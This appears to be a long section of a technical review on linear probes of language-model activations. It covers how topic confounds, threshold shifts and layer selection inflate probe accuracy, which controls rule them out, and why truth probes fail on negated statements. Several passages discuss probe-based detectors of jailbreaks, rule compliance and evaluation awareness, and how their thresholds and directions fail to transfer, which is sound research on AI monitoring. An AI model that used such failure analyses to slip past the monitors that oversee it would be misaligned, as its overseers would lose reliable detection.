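Choosing among layers is another way to fit accidents in the data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) replaced a probe's direction with random directions and used their usual procedure to pick the best of 17 layers on validation data. The average AUROC on the test data was 0.71, instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. At some layers a random direction happens to overlap slightly with a useful one, and the procedure selects these layers. A baseline of 0.5 is therefore too low for a probe whose layer was chosen this way.

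### All scores on the new topic shift

A change of topic moves all the activations, including the midpoint between true and false statements. Every score then shifts by

w·(m_new − m_training)

In the earlier example, element statements scored 6 and 4 instead of 1 and −1, a shift of 5. Moving the threshold from 0 to 5 fully restores accuracy because the probe already ranked statements within the topic correctly.

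Sadhu and colleagues found something close to this in texts about whether someone had broken a rule, drawn from 20 areas of regulation. Within an area, their difference-in-means probe for Llama-3.2-1B had an average AUROC of 0.952. When they applied a direction from one area to the others, the average was still 0.943. The thresholds transferred less reliably. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms in one area gave a median of 7% elsewhere, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of cases.

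The 20 directions were almost parallel. Sadhu and colleagues measured their effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if all directions are parallel and 20 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It was 1.47 for this model and between 3.2 and 3.5 for two models with 8 billion parameters. But the shared direction probably did not represent the intended concept, because deleting the rule from the text or replacing it with another did not reduce the probe's accuracy. A probe can transfer well because the same misleading feature appears in every topic.

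*Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a larger problem with thresholds in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers used 200 curated prompts to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Thresholds based on the same number of real-user prompts did better, so the problem was the type of prompt, not the number.

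A new threshold helps only if the probe still ranks examples well. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for risky prompts had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad contrast, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs. Even with new thresholds chosen using matched pairs, the error rate was between 23% and 33%, because the scores no longer separated the two classes well.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what structure activations need to avoid such failures. They considered linear classifiers for several yes-or-no concepts, trained by logistic regression on only some combinations of the concepts. They required each classifier to be right on all combinations and to give the same probabilities when trained on a different permitted set of combinations. They proved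 that each activation must then be a sum of vectors, one for each concept, and that the difference between a concept's "yes" and "no" vectors must be perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other concept.

If we treat truth and topic as two such concepts, their contributions add, so truth makes the same difference in every topic. The contributions are also at right angles, so changing the topic does not shift scores along the truth direction. Three families of image models had this structure only partly, and the more closely a model matched it, the better its classifiers did on new combinations of concepts.

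### The concept's direction changes with the topic

A probe can also fail because truth moves activations differently in each topic. The earlier model of a partly shared concept shows by how much:

Δ_k = a·u + b·v_k

where u is common to all topics and v_k belongs to topic k. Put the midpoint of each topic at zero, so that true statements are centred on Δ_k/2 and false ones on −Δ_k/2. Individual statements vary around these centres with standard deviation σ in every direction.

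A difference-in-means probe trained on K topics, with equally many statements from each, averages their differences:

w = a·u + (b/K)(v₁ + … + v_K)

Because u and the v_k are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of w is a² + K(b/K)² = a² + b²/K. The scores therefore have standard deviation σ√(a² + b²/K) within each class.

For a topic in the training set, the distance between the average true and false scores is

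w·Δ_k = a² + b²/K

With the threshold halfway between the averages, the probe makes a mistake when the noise exceeds half this distance. Dividing half the distance by the standard deviation gives the margin, and the accuracy is Φ(margin), where Φ is the normal distribution function:

accuracy on a familiar topic = Φ(√(a² + b²/K) / 2σ)

For a new topic, v_new is perpendicular to all of w, so only the shared part of Δ_new separates the scores. The distance between the averages is a², while the scores vary as much as before:

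accuracy on a new topic = Φ(a² / (2σ√(a² + b²/K)))

With a = 2, b = 6 and σ = 1, the formulas give these accuracies:

| Training topics (K) | Familiar topics | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |
| 9 | 92% | 76% |
| 36 | 87% | 81% |
| No limit | 84% | 84% |

Adding training topics improves transfer because the topic-specific parts of w, which contribute only noise on a new topic, partly cancel in the average. On a familiar topic, however, the part specific to that topic is useful. Training on nine topics instead of only cities reduces the weight of the city-specific direction to a ninth, and the other eight topic-specific directions add noise to the scores of city statements.

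The product of the two margins is a²/4σ² for every K, so one can rise only if the other falls. In this model, the probe with the best accuracy on familiar topics is therefore the one that transfers worst.

The limit of 84% is the accuracy of a probe that uses only u. A probe trained on the new topic would reach 99.9%, but training on other topics, however many, provides no information about v_new because we assumed the private directions are perpendicular. If they overlapped positively, the topics would have more in common than u, and transfer could be better.

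The calculation also assumes that a and b are the same for every topic, that the noise is normal and equal in all directions, and that each topic has as many true statements as false ones. The threshold is at each topic's own midpoint, including the new topic's, so a shift in the scores causes no errors. The calculation also assumes that the probe uses the exact averages.

In practice it has to estimate them. With nine topics, 100 true and 100 false statements per topic, and noise of standard deviation 1 in all 4,096 coordinates, estimation error raises the squared length of w from 8 to about 17.1. Accuracy falls from 92% to about 83% on familiar topics and from 76% to about 69% on a new one. Accuracy on the training statements is about 98%, because w includes some of the noise from each of them. As before, the loss would be smaller if the noise affected far fewer directions.

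The private direction v_k could be a misleading feature that accompanies truth only in topic k, rather than part of how the model represents truth. The formulas would be the same in either case. In the earlier example of obeying instructions, the differences between true and false answers are (2, 6) in training and (2, −6) in the test. Their alignment score is −0.8, even though truth has the same direction in both. To find out whether truth itself changes direction, a researcher has to vary the accompanying features separately from truth.

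### The transfer error between any two topics

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the error between two topics without assuming a shared direction and private ones. A probe points along one topic's difference in means, and α is the alignment score between that difference and the new topic's, Δ_new. Then

error on the new topic ≈ Φ(−α‖Δ_new‖ / 2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the new topic's scores within each class, for a probe direction of length 1. The proof is short. Along the probe's direction, only the part of Δ_new parallel to it counts, so the two classes are α‖Δ_new‖ apart. With the threshold halfway between them, an error occurs when the noise exceeds half that distance.

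An alignment score of 0 gives an error of 50%, and a negative score gives results worse than chance. For one training topic in the table above, α is 0.1 and ‖Δ_new‖ is √40, so the error is Φ(−0.32), or 38%, which matches the accuracy of 62%.

If the alignment score α is 0.5, the error is 31% when the new topic's classes are 2 standard deviations apart and 2% when they are 8 standard deviations apart. A moderate alignment score is therefore a reason to expect poor transfer only if the classes are also close together.

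The formula assumes normally distributed scores and a threshold at the new topic's midpoint. To find that midpoint, a researcher needs labels from the new topic or an unlabelled sample known to be balanced.

### What makes directions line up during training?

Yang and colleagues also studied how the alignment between contexts develops as a network learns. Their simplest case is a network without nonlinear functions, trained on red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles in equal numbers. As before, ν is the squared length of the interaction part, which has opposite signs for the two colours, divided by the squared length of the shared part. ν_in is its value in the inputs, and ν_out is its value in the outputs the network has to learn.

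Each part grows at a rate proportional to its current size, its strength in the inputs and its strength in the outputs. The growth is exponential at first, so a part that is stronger in the data pulls far ahead. It slows down once the part is large, which allows the weaker part to catch up somewhat. In a network with one hidden layer (one layer between input and output), the alignment finally settles at

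α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

For example, if ν_in = 1 and ν_out = 1/9, the alignment is 0 in the inputs and 0.8 in the outputs. The network's alignment ends up at 0.5.

Before that, alignment can rise above its final value. If a network starts with very small weights, the exponential stage lasts longer and alignment comes close to 1 before it falls. It stays there longer when the starting weights are smaller, so nearly perfect alignment could look permanent in a training run of ordinary length. One of these predictions held in small image networks, where smaller starting weights led to a higher peak.

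**Depth** brings the last layer closer to the outputs. With L hidden layers, the final alignment follows

arctanh α = (arctanh α_in + L·arctanh α_out) / (L + 1)

where α_in and α_out are the alignments in the inputs and outputs, and arctanh is a function that stretches the scale near 1 and −1. In the example, three hidden layers raise the alignment from 0.5 to 0.68 and six raise it to 0.74, and it can never exceed 0.8. If the outputs were less aligned than the inputs, extra layers would lower it.

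Within a deep network, the alignment changes gradually from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer. Yang and colleagues found a similar trend between an earlier area of the macaque visual system, V4, and a later one, IT. They trained probes on recordings from each area to detect whether a pictured object was natural, using one pair of categories, and tested them on another pair. Accuracy was 66% with activity from IT and 39% with activity from V4. Probes for whether an object had limbs or legs scored 60% and 37%. The test used only four categories of object.

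Nonlinear functions usually weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues proved this for two kinds of function in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. One kind includes ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying such a function multiplies the alignment by a factor between 0 and 1.

ReLU also makes the alignment depend more on the inputs. Without nonlinear functions, the alignment is always perfect when the outputs have no interaction part. With ReLU, under some symmetry assumptions, such outputs give perfect alignment only if the interaction part of the inputs is no larger than the shared part. If the interaction part is much larger, the alignment approaches −1.

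The researchers tested the weakening effect in the language model Gemma 4 E2B with 18 translation contrasts, such as English and Spanish. They took the difference between the activations for each word and its translation, and compared these differences across 80 word pairs. The average alignment at the last layer was 0.207, and it rose to 0.242 when they removed the layer's nonlinear function. Even with the function in place, probes trained on 40 of the pairs recognised the language of words in the other 40 with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Each difference comes from a single pair of words, so it contains much that is specific to those words, but training on 40 pairs averages much of this out.

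The theory covers two yes-or-no concepts whose four combinations are equally common, and it assumes that the shared and interaction parts are perpendicular. It also assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current activations, but in the researchers' simulations this was inaccurate early in training. The exact results for deep networks apply only to networks without nonlinear functions, the ReLU results apply only to networks with a single hidden layer, and none of the results cover attention.

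To predict how well a language model's truth directions for cities and elements align, we would also need to know ν_in and ν_out for truth. Language models learn to predict the next token, not to label statements as true or false, so there is no obvious way to determine ν_out. Yang and colleagues note that the interaction part of the outputs can be large in this kind of training, but they do not estimate it for truth.

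## Which tests tell a real concept from a topic confound?

No single test can show that a probe has found a concept, because each test rules out only some of the other explanations for a high score. The tests below run roughly from the weakest, which only check that the probe has learned more than its training examples, to those that change the text or the activations directly.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

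The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, train the same kind of probe on them and test it on new examples. The new examples are necessary because a linear probe with more coordinates than training examples can fit any labels perfectly. If accuracy on the new examples is 50% with shuffled labels and 90% with real ones, the probe trained on the real labels has done more than memorise its training examples.

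*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a harder control, the control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has the same random label wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe trained to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe can memorise almost any labelling of words. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

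Selectivity depends on the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the control task quite unlike the real one.

To detect a topic confound, we need a control at the level of topics. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has two controls that we can adapt. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying from earlier positions in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations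 at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher than the shuffled control's for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position could not explain all of their success.

The same method works with topic in place of position. In the earlier example, 90% of statements about cities and 10% of those about elements were true, so a probe that detected only the topic was right 90% of the time. If we shuffle the labels across the whole dataset, we break the link between topic and label, so the control scores 50% and the topic detector seems to pass. If we shuffle the labels only within each topic, 90% of the city statements and 10% of the element statements are still labeled true. The control then also scores 90%, which shows that topic alone can explain the probe's accuracy.

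Neither kind of shuffle rules out cues that correlate with truth within a topic. For example, statements about elements are more often true when they contain the word "solid", and shuffling breaks this link as well as the link to truth itself.

### Unrelated topic pairs

A probe's accuracy is also less impressive if the same method separates any two subjects equally well. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested this while studying how language models represent questions that are politically sensitive in China. He used 24 sensitive prompts on six subjects: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and Covid. He paired each with a control prompt on a subject unrelated to the Party. Linear probes separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models, at every layer he examined.

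In Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, probes also separated food from technology, science from history and geography from music with 100% accuracy on the training prompts. From the third layer on, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 100% on those prompts too. When Frank tested on prompts left out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, and those trained on the real labels scored between 73% and 100%, depending on the model.

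A probe for food versus technology would probably pass that stricter test too, because a language model represents what a text is about. If the positive and negative examples differ in subject, as Frank's sensitive prompts and controls do, the probe should be accurate on new examples whether or not the model represents the intended concept.

### Untrained networks

Another baseline is a probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why such a probe can do well. A random network computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth property. In a simulation, they fed points from a square through a random network and trained linear probes to recover each point's two coordinates. With about 100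 units, the probes recovered them nearly perfectly.

The researchers then trained probes on DINOv3, an image model, to read the positions of people and animals in computer-generated scenes. The probes explained 88% of the variation in position with the trained model and 33% with an untrained one. But the untrained figure rose to 66% when the researchers used cross-validation to choose the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. A baseline with badly chosen regularisation can make training look more important than it is.

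The researchers also drew scenes in two visual styles, trained the probes on one style and tested them on the other. They centred the activations separately for each style, so the test measured whether the probes' directions transferred, not their thresholds. The correlation between predicted and true positions was lower across styles than within one style, falling from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained model's lead barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42, which is better evidence that it learned something than its scores within one style.

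A probe can predict a property accurately even if that property explains little of the variation in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues tested the reverse of a probe's prediction by estimating activations from positions. Positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained model's.

An untrained language model still gives different words different vectors, so a probe on it can use simple wording cues. If a probe on the trained model scores much higher, such cues are unlikely to explain the whole score. But training also teaches a model about topics, so comparing it with an untrained model does not rule out a topic confound.

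### Text-only baselines

We can measure wording cues more directly by training a classifier on the text itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the accuracy of such a classifier the floor. Garg trained these classifiers on the same data as the probe, with only words, pairs of words and short sequences of characters as features.

He applied this to Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. The floor was near 50% within most datasets, including 46% for cities. It was 99% and 97% for the two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. High accuracy on these two datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

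Garg also trained the text classifier on some datasets and tested it on others, as Marks and Tegmark had done with their probes.

| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

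In the first two rows, wording learned from the training data is useless on the test data, yet the probes are almost always right. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

In the third row, the wording cue reverses, because the numbers that make a "larger than" statement true make the corresponding "smaller than" statement false. The smaller model's 7% could come from this cue, so it is not clear evidence that the model's truth direction reverses.

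Text-only baselines can also undermine well-known results. Earlier researchers had predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's classifiers reached 92% to 98% using only the text. Language models had written the conversations to reflect these attributes, so the text contained obvious clues. Garg points out that the model may still represent its users, but these scores don't establish that it does.

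When Garg trained the text classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The classifiers had therefore relied partly on GPT-3.5's writing style.

A probe can beat a text-only baseline and still rely on a confound. For example, a language model may represent how familiar or plausible a sentence is, which a small text classifier cannot work out from its training data. A stronger text classifier might also set a higher baseline. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares probes with much simpler classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. These rule out fewer confounds, but if one does well, the researcher knows exactly which cue to remove.

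### Balancing or pairing labels within topics

A researcher can also remove a topic confound from the training data by giving every topic the same share of true statements, so that the topic no longer predicts the label. In the earlier formula for cities and elements, the term (0.9 − 0.1)(m_cities − m_elements) then becomes zero, and the pooled difference in means contains only the effect of truth.

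Pairing goes further. We match each positive example with a negative one on the same topic and average the differences:

w = (1/n) [(x₁⁺ − x₁⁻) + … + (xₙ⁺ − xₙ⁻)]

If a contribution is the same for both members of a pair, it cancels out. *CG-Probes* gives this as a reason for pairing hospital queries within topics.

Pairing does not remove consistent differences between the positive and negative examples. If a language model rewrites every negative example to make the positive one, for instance, the two may also differ in style. Frank's prompts are paired too, but each pair compares a sensitive subject with an unrelated one, so the pairing does not hold the topic fixed.

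### Leaving out one topic

A leave-one-topic-out test excludes cues that work only on the training topics, such as the word "solid" in statements about elements.

Frank held out each of his six sensitive subjects in turn, together with its controls. Average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. He concludes that the models represent political sensitivity as a general concept.

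His data allow a simpler explanation. All the sensitive prompts concern subjects tied to China and its government, while the controls do not. A probe trained on Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong could learn only to detect whether a prompt is about China, and it would still classify the Tiananmen prompts correctly. Holding out one subject during training cannot reveal a confound that all the subjects share. Shuffling the labels does not help either, because it breaks the label's link to China as well as its link to sensitivity.

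To separate the two explanations, Frank would need both sensitive and harmless prompts about China, such as questions about Tiananmen and questions about Chinese cooking. A probe should tell them apart only if it detects political sensitivity rather than China as a topic. Sadhu and colleagues' probes for rule-breaking had a similar weakness, because they worked just as well without the rule.

Frank's test sets are also very small. He describes them as containing 2 to 8 prompts, but the sizes he lists add up to 24 prompts instead of 48. He also reports 94% on the Tiananmen prompts, which is impossible with eight prompts (seven correct would be 87.5%) but fits 15 out of 16. The sets probably contained 4 to 16 prompts. Even then, a perfect score on four prompts is compatible with a true accuracy of only 40%, by the usual exact 95% interval. Frank gives intervals of zero width for the three models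 with perfect scores, but only because his method resamples the observed scores, and resampling perfect scores always produces a perfect score.

### Training and testing on every pair of topics

A leave-one-topic-out test can also succeed because the training data contain a close relative of the missing topic. Suppose truth moves activations by (2, 0) for cities and rivers and by (0, 2) for elements and compounds. If we leave out cities, the average difference over the other three topics is

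(⅓)[(2, 0) + (0, 2) + (0, 2)] = (⅔, 4/3)

Its dot product with (2, 0) is 4/3, so true statements about cities still score higher than false ones. With little noise and a suitable threshold, the probe passes the test. By symmetry, the same is true for the other three topics, even though geography and chemistry have perpendicular truth directions.

A researcher can detect this problem with a full transfer matrix, which means training one probe on each topic alone and testing it on every topic. This gives K × K scores for K topics. In the example, probes transfer between cities and rivers and between elements and compounds, but score at chance on every other pair of different topics. Leaving all of geography out of training would also reveal the problem.

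The diagonal of the matrix shows each probe's score on new examples from its own topic. A high score there means that the activations contain the information. The matrix may not be symmetric, because transfer also depends on how far apart the classes are in the new topic.

Every result in the matrix needs its own text-only baseline, as the 0% for number comparisons shows. Researchers should also report all results, including failures. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes predict whether a model will output a particular marker. One direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485. Reporting only the first figure would be very misleading.

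### Changing a nuisance while the concept stays fixed

If researchers can name a likely confound, they can change it in the text and see whether the probe's score moves. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such a property a nuisance: it differs from the target concept but may be correlated with it. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N do the same for the nuisance. Compare two scores:

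s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N

Every positive example scores at least 1 under s₂, and every negative example scores at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when the nuisance changes.

One of Klein's experiments used restaurant reviews. The target was whether the writer liked the service, and the nuisance was whether the writer liked the food. In the training data, the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Klein then compared test reviews with edited versions in which only the opinion of the food had changed. The measure was

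nuisance sensitivity = average change in score / distance between the average scores of the two target classes

A value of 0 means that changing the nuisance has no net effect on the score, and 1 means it moves the score as much as changing the target does. Klein used two language models to check that each edit changed only what was intended. As a control, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which moved scores by a median of 0.01 to 0.06 on the same scale.

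For each of four combinations of target and nuisance, Klein trained many linear probes at different layers and with different methods. The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
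| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

A probe can therefore rely on a confound several times as much as another probe with the same accuracy. For some probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class.

First-person wording was about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), but Klein selected training examples in which it correlated with sentiment, and the probes learned to use it. When the training data had no such correlation, the net effect mostly disappeared, except in the restaurant reviews, where the target and nuisance directions were aligned, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83.

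Klein also tried removing the nuisance direction before training a logistic-regression probe. For surgeons and nurses in Qwen, this lowered the probe's sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 without a meaningful loss of AUROC. An easier option, which needs nuisance labels but no edited texts, is to choose the probe that does best on development examples where the target and nuisance disagree. In the restaurant reviews, this lowered the sensitivity for Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by 0.012.

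This test rules out only the nuisances that researchers think of, and it is hard to edit one feature of a text without changing others. A further check using language models flagged 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for leaving the text broken.

Some nuisance variables are impossible to change on their own. If Frank replaced Tiananmen with a protest in another country, he would remove China from the prompt, but the question would probably also stop being politically sensitive in China. He could more easily keep China in the prompt and change whether the question is sensitive.

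### Erasing the shared direction and training again

The next test measures how much of a concept's encoding the topics share. A researcher estimates the shared direction on the training topics, removes it from the activations and trains a new probe within each topic. If the new probes fail, the shared direction contained all the linearly readable information about the concept. If they succeed on their own topics but not on others, each topic also has its own direction, as in Bürger and colleagues' experiment with cities.

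The earlier model of a partly shared concept, with a = 2, b = 6 and σ = 1, shows why retraining is necessary. A probe trained on one topic was right 99.9% of the time on that topic and 62% of the time on another. After we remove the shared direction u, a new probe still gets 99.9% on its own topic, because Φ(6/2) ≈ 0.999, but 50% on another.

A new probe may succeed in a topic by finding a cue such as "solid" rather than a direction for truth specific to that topic, so it needs a text-only baseline there. If the probe still transfers to other topics, the researcher has not removed everything the topics share, perhaps because the estimate used too few examples. As a further control, removing a random direction shows how much damage erasure does by itself.

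### Causal intervention

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To find out, researchers change activations along the probe's direction and observe how the model's output changes. This can reveal differences between probes that their accuracy doesn't show, as it did for the two kinds of probe Marks and Tegmark compared.

Frank ranks causal intervention above accuracy on left-out categories as evidence about a concept. Intervention is better evidence that the model uses a direction, but it does not identify what the direction represents, because confounds can also affect behaviour. For example, if a model has learned to be careful with every question about China, removing an "about China" direction could change its answers to sensitive questions.

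A more informative experiment estimates the direction on some topics and tests the intervention on others. It also includes cases that separate the concept from the confound, such as harmless questions about China. Intervening with random directions of the same length shows how much an arbitrary change of that size affects the output.

### Uncertainty over topics

Even a well-designed test on new topics may involve too few of them. Suppose a probe has these accuracies on six left-out topics:

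0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.62, 0.41

The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.23. With six topics, the 95% interval for the mean uses a multiplier of 2.57 from the t distribution:

2.57 × 0.23 / √6 ≈ 0.24

The interval runs from 0.56 to just above 1. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the calculation is only approximate.

Now suppose each topic has 100 statements and we treat all 600 as independent:

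1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 600) ≈ 0.03

We know the probe's accuracy on these six topics to within ±0.03, but its average accuracy on topics in general, which is usually what researchers want to know, only to within ±0.24. Adding more statements per topic narrows the first interval but hardly affects the second. If accuracy continued to vary this much between topics, it would take about 23 topics to narrow the second interval to ±0.10.

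The 95% range for a single new topic is wider still, at ±0.64, which excludes very little. Even these figures assume that the topics are a random sample and that their scores are independent. In practice, researchers choose convenient topics, and any two of the six probes share four of their five training topics.

The mean also hides the fact that four topics score at least 0.90 while the other two are close to chance or below it. Real results vary by topic too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a nonlinear truth probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy questions and 0.61 for abstract algebra. A paper should therefore give the score for every topic and calculate its interval over topics.

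### Choosing the layer and regularisation

A left-out topic no longer counts as new if its labels were used to choose the probe. Suppose probes at 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 80% on that topic, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 12 scores will average about 88%. Neighbouring layers usually have similar errors, which reduces this upward bias but does not remove it.

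Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results on the left-out categories. He also gives the average over a range of middle and late layers he fixed in advance. For Qwen3-8B, the best layer scored 97.9% and the average was 96.7%. For GLM-4, the figures were 94.8% and 78.8%, and for Phi-4 they were 99.0% and 83.3%. Some layers really are better than others, so these gaps don't show how much of the higher figure comes from luck in choosing the layer.

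The solution is to use two loops. The outer loop leaves out the test topic. The inner loop uses only the remaining topics and leaves out each of them in turn. The researcher chooses the layer and regularisation with the best average score in the inner loop, trains one probe with these settings on all the remaining topics, and tests it once on the test topic.

The inner loop should hold out whole topics rather than random examples. A random split favors settings that work well on familiar topics, and in the earlier model of a partly shared concept, probes that did best on familiar topics transferred worst to new ones.

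Control probes also need suitable regularisation. For shuffled labels, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses the regularisation chosen for the real probe, so that both probes have the same capacity to memorise. For a probe on an untrained network, regularisation should be chosen separately, because the network's activations vary on a different scale. In Kutluozen and colleagues' experiment, choosing it separately doubled the baseline.

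### What each test can exclude

| Test | Confounds it can exclude | Confounds that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across the dataset, scored on new examples | Memorised training examples | Topic; any cue that predicts the label |
| Labels shuffled within topics | Different shares of positive examples in each topic | Cues within a topic |
| Unrelated topic pairs | None, but they show whether a high score is unusual | Topic; any cue that predicts the label |
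| Untrained network | Cues that random features can provide | Topics and cues that the model learned to represent |
| Text-only baseline, within and across datasets | Simple wording cues | Familiarity, plausibility and other properties that the model computes |
| Labels balanced within topics | Topic as a predictor of the label | Cues within a topic |
| Positive and negative examples paired within topics | Anything the two members of a pair share | Anything that differs consistently within pairs |
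| Leave-one-topic-out | Cues that work only on the training topics | Cues common to all topics; cues from a closely related topic |
| Full transfer matrix | Success that depends on a closely related training topic | Cues common to all topics |
| Changing a nuisance with the concept fixed | The nuisance that the researcher changes | Every other nuisance; side effects of the edits |
| Erasing the shared direction and training again | The shared direction as the only source of a within-topic score | Confounds in the shared direction or in what is left |
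| Causal intervention | Information that the model does not use | Confounds that affect behaviour |

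## Why do truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones?

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, so a truth probe's score should change sign too. Probes trained only on plain statements often fail this test. The main explanation is that the activations contain one direction that tracks truth in every statement and another that tracks a property that coincides with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

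### The first probes and the negation test

In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell argued that a language model needs some internal representation of truth to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is likely to call that a misconception. Their true/false classifier averaged 71% accuracy on held-out topics when trained on activations from the best layer of OPT-6.7B. The same kind of classifier averaged only 54% when trained on sentence vectors from BERT, so simple wording cues probably contributed little.

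Two months later, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these classifiers for LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They added 10,000 statements about capitals to the original six topics and kept the best of ten classifiers for each topic and layer. At layer 56 of 60, accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 73% for animals to 97% for capitals, whose statements overlap with those about cities.

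They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They reasoned that if a model has beliefs, its attitudes to a statement and its negation should be consistent.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
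| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, with extra training data | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, with extra training data | 60% | 63% | 57% |

The extra training data consisted of the plain statements on the tested topic and the negated statements on the other topic. A classifier tested on negated facts had therefore been trained on the plain versions of those facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, yet it did little better than chance.

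Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more generally. An accuracy of 37%, well below chance, suggests the kind of reversal described earlier.

### Truth and close association

Marks and Tegmark proposed that this other feature might be how closely the things in a statement are associated. For example, "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false, but both mention the same two closely associated places.

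The probability that a model assigns to a text behaves similarly. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although that completion makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, it was 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

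Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth probes only detected how probable the text was. They trained other probes on text that made no factual claims, labeled by whether its last token was likely or unlikely. These probes were accurate on plain statements about Spanish vocabulary but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Truth probes that work on both kinds of data must therefore use something besides probability.

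The researchers also plotted activations from LLaMA-2-13B for true and false statements about cities. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and lined up in later layers. One interpretation is that the model first computes whether the terms in a statement are associated, and then a more general representation of truth.

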